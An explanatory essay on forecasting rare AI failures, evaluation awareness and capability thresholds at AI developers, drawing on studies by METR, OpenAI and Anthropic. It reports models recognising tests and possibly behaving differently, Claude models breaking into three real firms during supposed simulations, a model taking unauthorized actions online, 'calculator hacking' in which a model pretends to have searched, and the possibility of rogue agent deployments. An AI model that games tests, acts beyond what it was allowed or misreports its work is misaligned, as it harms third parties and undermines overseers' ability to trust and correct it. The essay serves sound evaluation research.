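A forecast can be wrong because the true curve bends away from the fitted line beyond the sample, as it can with extended IQ norms, or because the sample lacks a rare kind of prompt. In one of Schwarzer and Niekum's experiments, a model had to keep a password secret, and 0.32% of the prompts were attacks that a computer had optimized against it. A random sample of 44 prompts has an 87% chance of containing no such attack, and no curve fitted to that sample could then predict how the model responds to one. A sample of 891 prompts has a 94% chance of containing at least one.

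*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) suggests that more precise estimates of each prompt's probability could improve the forecasts. This would reduce the noise in the ten points, but it wouldn't add the missing kinds of prompt. Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model so that its worst failures follow the line. In the password game, this cut the squared error of the forecast by a factor of about 60. But they warn that a model trained against a risk score may lower the score without becoming safer.

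The most serious objection is that the mix of situations can change between testing and deployment, while Jones and colleagues assumed that it stays the same. When Schwarzer and Niekum sampled only the mildest kind of prompt and used the other kinds for deployment, the squared error rose from 3.08 to 13.83. They also proved that two sets of prompts can be almost identical by common statistical measures and still differ by any amount in their worst cases, if the deployment is large enough.

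Developers should expect such changes. People find new uses for a more capable model, those who want harmful answers keep changing their prompts until one works, and a model with a new tool can fail in ways that were impossible in earlier conversations.

### When models recognize a test

A model may also behave differently if it can tell that it is being tested. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5.2 transcripts of its own work and asked whether each one came from a test or from real use. It classified 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts from traditional evaluations as tests, but only 5.4% of those from real ChatGPT conversations. It seemed to rely mostly on obvious cues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py.

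A model that can spot a test when asked may not think about being tested while it works. Williams and colleagues therefore also used a model to search GPT-5.2's written reasoning for such thoughts. In evaluations of alignment (whether a model acts as its developers intend), GPT-5.2 explicitly reasoned that it was in an alignment test in 1.2% to 26.8% of samples, compared with 0.018% of real conversations. Broader reasoning about how people oversee or grade the model appeared in 62% to 76% of the alignment samples and 0.12% of the real conversations.

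These figures show how often the model recognized a test, but not how much this changed its scores. An audit by Fonseca Rivera and colleagues gives some idea of how large the change could be. They told models that they were being evaluated and instructed them to be as cautious as possible. The models' estimated safety rose by a median of 1.69 units, enough to raise the success rate on an item with a discrimination of 1 from 50% to 84%. Much of that rise probably came from the instruction rather than from knowing about the test. To isolate the effect of recognition, testers would have to run the same tasks with and without the cues that give the test away.

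Even a small effect of recognizing tests could matter for rare failures. In the worst case, a model recognizes 99% of the trials as tests and always behaves well in those. Then only about 100 of 10,000 trials without a failure are evidence about its behavior in real use, and the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3% on the failure rate instead of 0.03%.

### When the simulation was real

In 2026, several Claude models made the opposite mistake and acted on real systems during what they had been told was a simulation. Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 30, 2026) that the models had reached the internet during security tests and broken into the systems of three organizations. *Claude AI breaches three firms during tests* (Moyo, 2026) identifies them as Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal research model. They had been told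 they had no internet access, but a mistake in an outside partner's test environment had connected them.

In September, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth case, which dated from January and involved an early version of Opus 4.6. The company's original search covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed a set that included this case. A wider search of 481 million transcripts found no other case as serious. All four incidents happened in evaluations that the same partner built, and the models ran without the security safeguards of the released versions, as is standard in such tests. Anthropic has signed an agreement giving METR wide access to transcripts and staff for an independent investigation.

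Breaking into the target is the correct answer in a sealed security exercise, but the same commands are an intrusion when the target belongs to a real company. A grader can't tell the difference without knowing what the test machine is connected to. Evaluators usually worry that a model will behave better when it recognizes a test. Here the models may have behaved worse because they thought they were in a simulation, where breaking into a company harms nobody. Results from an announced simulation are therefore weak evidence of how carefully a model acts when it believes the consequences are real.

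The original search found three incidents, or about one in 47,000 transcripts. If such incidents occurred independently at that rate, a test of 10,000 runs would have an 81% chance of finding none. The rate among runs with internet access must have been higher, because the search also covered runs that may not have had it.

Fixing the connection error would not prevent every incident of this kind. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate test in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 access to the live internet, where the model took a series of unauthorized actions.

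### Checking forecasts against real use

Williams and colleagues used real conversations to forecast a model's behavior and to check the forecasts. They took a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user message, and had an unreleased model write the next reply. A grading model then counted misbehavior in 20 categories. After the release, the same grader did this for real conversations with the new model. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases.

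The model recognised the simulated conversations as tests much less often than it did ordinary tests. On all three measures of recognition, the rates for simulated conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use.

The forecasts were best at predicting large changes. When the rate of some misbehavior changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% for OpenAI's usual sets of difficult prompts. This comparison covers only the categories for which both methods exist. Predicted and actual rates correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. That figure is less impressive than it looks, because some kinds of misbehavior are far more common than others, and even a crude forecast would get much of that pattern right.

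For GPT-5.4, the simulation was no more accurate overall than assuming that nothing would change. It was more accurate in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. The researchers fixed these forecasts before looking at the real rates, although they had updated the method after the model's release.

The simulation's largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Most of this error came from differences between the simulated and real environments. Without those differences, the largest error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5.

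Outside researchers can't use OpenAI's private conversations, so Williams and colleagues also tried WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, but the estimates were still accurate enough to show roughly which failures are common and which are rare.

Developers could validate such forecasts more convincingly by publishing them before each release and checking whether they are more accurate than assuming no change. They would also need to include releases that change how people use the model, since a method that works from one chat model to the next may fail when the model gets new tools. And they would need a separate way to count failures after release. If the same grader produces both the forecast and the count, any deception it can't detect will be missing from both, and the forecast will look accurate.

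Very rare failures are even harder to measure. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. A billion real conversations would contain about 100 such failures, but if the grader wrongly flags one harmless conversation in 100,000, it would also raise about 10,000 false alarms. People would then have to read roughly a hundred flagged conversations to find each real failure. They would learn the true rate only after the failures had reached users, but could then judge whether to trust the same forecasting method for the next model.

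## What can safety decisions rest on when tests no longer rule a danger out?

A developer has to choose a model's safeguards before anyone knows how people will use it. The leading companies base this choice on written safety policies with capability thresholds. Each threshold describes a dangerous ability, such as helping someone with an undergraduate science degree make a biological weapon, and the policy sets the safeguards that a model with that ability needs. The first version of Anthropic's policy, published in 2023, grouped these safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have similar frameworks.

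Companies can rarely test a threshold directly, because doing so could mean having a model help build a weapon. They use rule-out evaluations instead, which are easier tests that any model with the dangerous ability should pass. If a model fails one, the company takes this as evidence that the model lacks the ability.

### Why failing is more informative than passing

A model that fails a rule-out evaluation probably lacks the dangerous ability, but a model that passes may lack it too, just as someone who can boil an egg may not be able to run a restaurant kitchen. Suppose evaluators start with a 10% chance that a new model has the ability, and a model with the ability would pass the test 98% of the time. The table shows how the result should change their estimate, depending on how easy the test is for models without the ability.

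| Chance that a model without the ability passes | Chance of danger if the model fails | Chance of danger if the model passes |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.2% | 52% |
| 50% | 0.4% | 18% |
| 95% | 4.3% | 10.3% |

As harmless models improve, the test moves down the table. In the last row, a pass barely changes the estimate, so it is not evidence of danger. But evaluators have lost the failing result that would have let them put the danger below 1%, so developers lose that reassurance well before saturation shows that a model is dangerous.

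Even a failed test is reassuring only if the model performed as well as it could, with good tools. If a dangerous model would fail 40% of the time because of a poor setup, a failure in the middle row lowers the estimated chance that the model is dangerous only from 10% to about 8%. For this reason, Anthropic also tests versions of its models without safety training and uses the highest score any version gets.

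The International AI Safety Report 2026, a review of the evidence led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes a more general "evaluation gap" in which pre-release test results don't reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in practice.

### Sixteen employees and a threshold

AI that speeds up AI research is the clearest case of a danger that tests can no longer rule out. Anthropic worries about this ability partly because faster AI progress could make every other threat arrive sooner. In early 2026, its threshold, AI R&D-4, was the ability to fully automate the job of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company.

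Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, released with the model in February, reports that the model had "roughly reached" the benchmark scores set in advance as the limit for straightforwardly ruling the danger out. With an experimental scaffold (the software that gives a model tools and organizes its work), the model more than doubled its usual performance on one AI research test. Anthropic still concluded that Opus 4.6 was below the threshold, relying mainly on staff impressions of how it handled long, complex tasks and on a survey of 16 employees. By Anthropic's account, none of them believed that the model could fully automate such a job.

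METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) examined the survey. The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". All sixteen people would have given that answer whether they each put the chance at 1% or 45%, though a company should treat those two situations very differently.

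Five of the 16 first gave a different answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had been thinking of another threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. One of them never directly answered the question as intended, so the accurate result was 15 answers below 50% and one missing. Anthropic may well have been right about the misunderstandings, but it followed up only on answers that implied more risk, so it would have missed anyone who misread the question in the other direction.

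The survey's wording may also have influenced employees' answers. Its title mentioned ASL-4, and its introduction described the survey as a main input to the decision about that level. The key question appeared in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months".

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. It relied on its own tests and on months of use without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field. This is good evidence, but much of it came after the release, so it couldn't have helped Anthropic decide whether to release the model.

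METR also objected to the threshold itself. If AI systems wrote all the code, ran all the experiments and analyzed the results while people chose the direction, research could speed up enormously without fully automating anyone's job. A correct "no" to the survey's question would not rule out such a speedup.

### Assuming that the threshold has been crossed

A company that can't rule out a capability can apply the safeguards anyway. OpenAI did this in February 2026 when it treated GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, as having reached its "High" level for cybersecurity without definitive evidence that it had. Anthropic took a similar approach to one part of its research threshold, AI R&D-4. It had promised to write a sabotage risk report to that threshold's standard for every model more capable than Opus 4.5, so that compliance wouldn't depend on a difficult judgment about capability.

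Adopting safeguards as a precaution is sensible when they exist and are practical to adopt. A sabotage report takes some staff time. The measures Anthropic recommends for fully automated research are much more demanding, and include security strong enough to keep well-resourced states from stealing the model. A company without such security can't add it the week before a launch, so it still needs to know whether the model has crossed the threshold.

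### Trials of people working with AI

In an uplift trial, researchers randomly assign people to do a task with or without a model, then compare the results. This measures how much the model helps people, which is closer to the real danger than its score on an exam. Anthropic's evaluations of Opus 4.6 included two such trials in biology, one on virology protocols.

Small trials can miss a real effect. With ten people in each group and a standard deviation of 20 points in their scores, the difference between the group averages has a standard error of about 9 points. A trial of that size would, more often than not, find no statistically significant benefit from a model that truly adds 15 points. If a company treats "no significant uplift" as ruling out the danger, running a smaller trial makes its model more likely to pass. Researchers also can't let volunteers make a real pathogen, so they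 have to infer the danger from a written protocol or a harmless substitute.

Trials on programmers avoid the second problem, because the participants can do their normal work. In METR's first trial, in early 2025, 16 experienced open-source developers worked on 246 tasks from their own projects and could use AI on a randomly selected subset of the tasks. They took 19% longer with AI but believed afterwards that it had made them 20% faster.

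METR (2026) reports that newer models do seem to speed developers up, but that better tools have made the follow-up study's method unreliable. Some developers refused to take part, and others kept certain tasks out of the study. One participant quoted by METR admits to avoiding tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours and that would otherwise take 20, for fear of having to do them by hand.

Suppose a developer has five tasks that each take 20 hours without AI and two hours with it, and five others that take two hours either way. All ten take 110 hours without AI and 20 hours with it, so AI makes her 5.5 times as fast. If she submits only the second five to the trial, it finds no speed-up. The experiment has a kind of ceiling, because the more useful AI becomes, the fewer people will agree to work without it, and the tasks they withhold are the ones on which it helps most.

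### Asking researchers how much faster they are

Surveys can estimate how much AI helps people without requiring anyone to give it up. In a survey by METR (2026), respondents said that AI tools had multiplied the value of their work by a median of 1.4 to 2, depending on the question, and their speed by 3. They estimated that AI multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and predicted 2.5 for March 2027.

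The trend in the estimates may be more reliable than the estimates themselves, because people who exaggerate by the same factor each year still report the right growth rate. But METR's staff gave lower estimates than any other group it examined, perhaps because they knew that developers in the first trial had misjudged their speed. If knowing about one study can noticeably lower people's estimates, those estimates are a poor basis for a threshold.

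Self-reports were already disputed in November 2025. A critic quoted by wunan, a LessWrong user, complained that all of Anthropic's AI research tests for Opus 4.5 were close to saturation, while power users reported a median gain of 2 times and a mean gain of more than 3 times. The critic suspected the reports were inflated but saw little evidence in the system card to rule out a dramatic acceleration.

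Records of output are harder to exaggerate. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, applied several standard economic models to this figure and concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled the effective output of Anthropic's researchers. He assumed that the code was as good and as concise as before, which is doubtful if AI writes longer code. Some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusion.

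### What "twice as fast" means

In 2026, Anthropic changed the research threshold from a description of a job to a measurement of progress. Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July 8, a model crosses the threshold if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if there is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress.

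Dramatic acceleration means that capabilities improve at twice the expected rate and twice the fastest rate sustained over at least three model generations without much help from AI. It must also be plausible that automation is a substantial cause and that the trend will lead to even greater acceleration.

Doubling the rate of progress takes much more than doubling researchers' productivity. In the policy's example, a company normally triples both its computing power and the efficiency of its algorithms in a year, a combined gain of 3 × 3 = 9. Doubling that rate means making two years' progress in one, a gain of 9 × 9 = 81. If computing power still only triples, algorithms have to become 27 times as efficient, which is three years' worth of algorithmic progress in one year.

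Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much faster researchers would have to work to triple algorithmic progress with the same computing power. If labor and computing power for experiments contribute equally to new algorithms, as she assumes, this takes 3² = 9 times as much labor. She suggests that researchers may now need a speed-up of about 10 times to maintain the pace, because easy ideas run out sooner when research goes faster. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times.

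The match is less impressive than it looks. Cotra's formula gives labor a weight of 50%. With a weight of 70%, researchers would need to be about 5 times as fast, and with 30%, about 39 times as fast. Cotra calls her figure very uncertain. The staff's figure of 12 has the same weakness as other self-reports.

### METR's study of acceleration at Anthropic

The most thorough attempt to measure such an acceleration is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on November 5. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks examining internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use, and holding about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment from Anthropic apart from free use of its models.

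METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3. The main public evidence comes from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index:

| Analysis | Rate since October 2025, relative to the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times |
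| 95% confidence interval for the main estimate | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Range across other reasonable analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 |

A threshold of 2 falls inside both ranges, so this evidence doesn't show whether Anthropic has crossed it. The 1.4 is also hard to interpret. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. METR also notes that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, so the index has the same problem the study was meant to get around.

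The estimate also depends on which models are included. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump, at Claude Mythos, followed by progress at the old rate. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) Adding recent internal models strengthens the case for a lasting acceleration and raises the estimate from about 1.7, in an earlier system card, to 1.9. Outsiders who rely on public releases will therefore tend to notice an acceleration late.

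METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought that other factors had probably contributed in late 2025. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

Readers have to take much of this on trust because Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR could say which conclusions depended on the redacted material but could not show it. METR adds that much of this material had several plausible interpretations. The published index figures are therefore only part of the case for "about twice", and METR considers them the weaker part.

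### The same evidence on both sides of a line

The dispute over Anthropic's August risk report shows how much can depend on a small difference. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic acknowledged in the public version that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Anthropic was less certain in a private version that METR read. Its central estimate was just below 2, and although it suspected this was too high, it allowed that the true figure might exceed 2. METR calculated from one of the leading indicators in the private version that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97.

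No measurement in this field can distinguish 1.97 from 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

By November, Anthropic was telling prospective investors, in its filing for a public share offering, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study, thinks the published results show that the company has already met it. The two sides agree on nearly all the facts but disagree about how confident a company must be before it says it has met the threshold. The threshold's definition doesn't specify this.

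### Measuring automation without an exam

Evaluators can also look for the effects of automation inside a company. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose 14 measures, including the familiar benchmarks, trials and surveys. Several others need no answer key:

| Measure | What the company would record | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Compute efficiency | How much less computing power it takes each year to reach a fixed score | People's ideas also raise efficiency, and the fixed score can become too easy |
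| Researchers' time | Hours spent on coding, planning, checking AI work and so on | Staff may object to the tracking or change their habits because of it |
| Capital share | Computing costs as a share of all research spending | It also rises when chips become more expensive |
| Defects in AI work | Share of AI-written code and analyses that turn out to be faulty, by how closely people checked them | Nobody counts the faults that nobody finds |
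| Permission lists | What AI systems may do without human approval | A company may grant permissions that its systems rarely use |
| Subversion incidents | Cases in which an AI system sabotaged research or hid misbehavior | Better detection looks like worse behavior |

Since each measure has a different weakness, Chan and colleagues recommend reading them together. For example, it would be worrying if a company used AI for more of its high-stakes decisions while the share of faulty AI work was rising. A company might also find that AI was speeding up capabilities work more than safety work, which a single figure for acceleration would not show.

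These measures can keep changing after a model has passed every test, but most of them show automation only once it is under way, whereas rule-out tests were supposed to give earlier warning. Many of the figures are also commercially sensitive, so Chan and colleagues suggest that companies could share some of them only with auditors or governments.

### Can experts' judgment replace the tests?

The case for relying on judgment is that people can weigh evidence that no test covers. A researcher who uses a model every day may notice that it loses track of a project's purpose after a week, or that it can't tell a promising result from a lucky one. Anthropic gave METR examples of Opus 4.6's mistakes and data on how its staff used the model, and METR counted this as meaningful evidence of lower risk. Anthropic expects evaluations of long, complex work to depend more on experts, as its evaluations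 of biological risk already do. In its current policy, the company says it can't specify in advance which evaluations will show that a threshold has been passed.

Critics object that nobody can reproduce such a judgment. Another 16 employees might have answered differently, and some of the original 16 changed their answers after a conversation. Experts can also all make the same mistake. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

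The people who make these judgments also have an interest in the outcome. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision on Opus 4.6. Finding that a model has crossed a threshold can lead to costly safeguards and delay a product. But for a company about to sell shares, a finding of rapid acceleration may also be good advertising, so the direction of the bias isn't always obvious.

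Outside reviewers have less at stake, but they depend on the company for access. When METR reviewed the February report, Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it did not and made no redactions. In the November study, before METR had reached any conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. One member of METR's team had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR acknowledges that criticizing redactions could cost it access.

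Still, outsiders with access have published conclusions a company might not have volunteered. In its first Frontier Risk Report, METR examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It concluded that agents working inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without people's knowledge.

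Companies could make staff judgments easier to check, though they would still not be tests. METR recommends larger surveys with neutral wording, and either an answer option such as "<1% chance" or a free choice of percentage. If staff also wrote down dated forecasts of what a model would be able to do, companies could later see whose judgment deserved trust. Greenblatt's estimate seems to have been too low, but it is still useful because he gave a number that others could compare with the outcome.

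### What the policies now require

Anthropic's policy now relies more on judgment. In version 3.0, from February 2026, the company replaced the fixed safety levels for future models with the expectation that, at each threshold, a developer should make a strong case that its models won't cause a catastrophe. It also separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it can't commit to following alone. It argues that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace.

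*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defense of the move away from "hard commitments", anticipates that the move will upset some people. Their complaint is reasonable, because outsiders can see when a company breaks a fixed limit on test scores, whereas the company can nearly always find some argument that its model is safe. But if every new model reaches the limit, the company would have to stop all releases or, more likely, would rewrite the rule.

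The policy relies on disclosure and outside review to check the arguments. Anthropic must publish regular risk reports that cover its models' capabilities, the threats they could pose and the safeguards in place, with sensitive details redacted. Once its models reach the automated-research threshold, at least one expert, disinterested outside party must review the reports.

This makes the strictest review depend on the threshold that is hardest to measure. While the estimate is 1.97, Anthropic decides whether the requirement applies, though it has already invited METR in before settling that question. It thinks third parties should eventually decide which developers have to make a safety case and whether the case is good enough. GovAI notes that company frameworks have served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act, so how companies word their thresholds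 can also affect the law.
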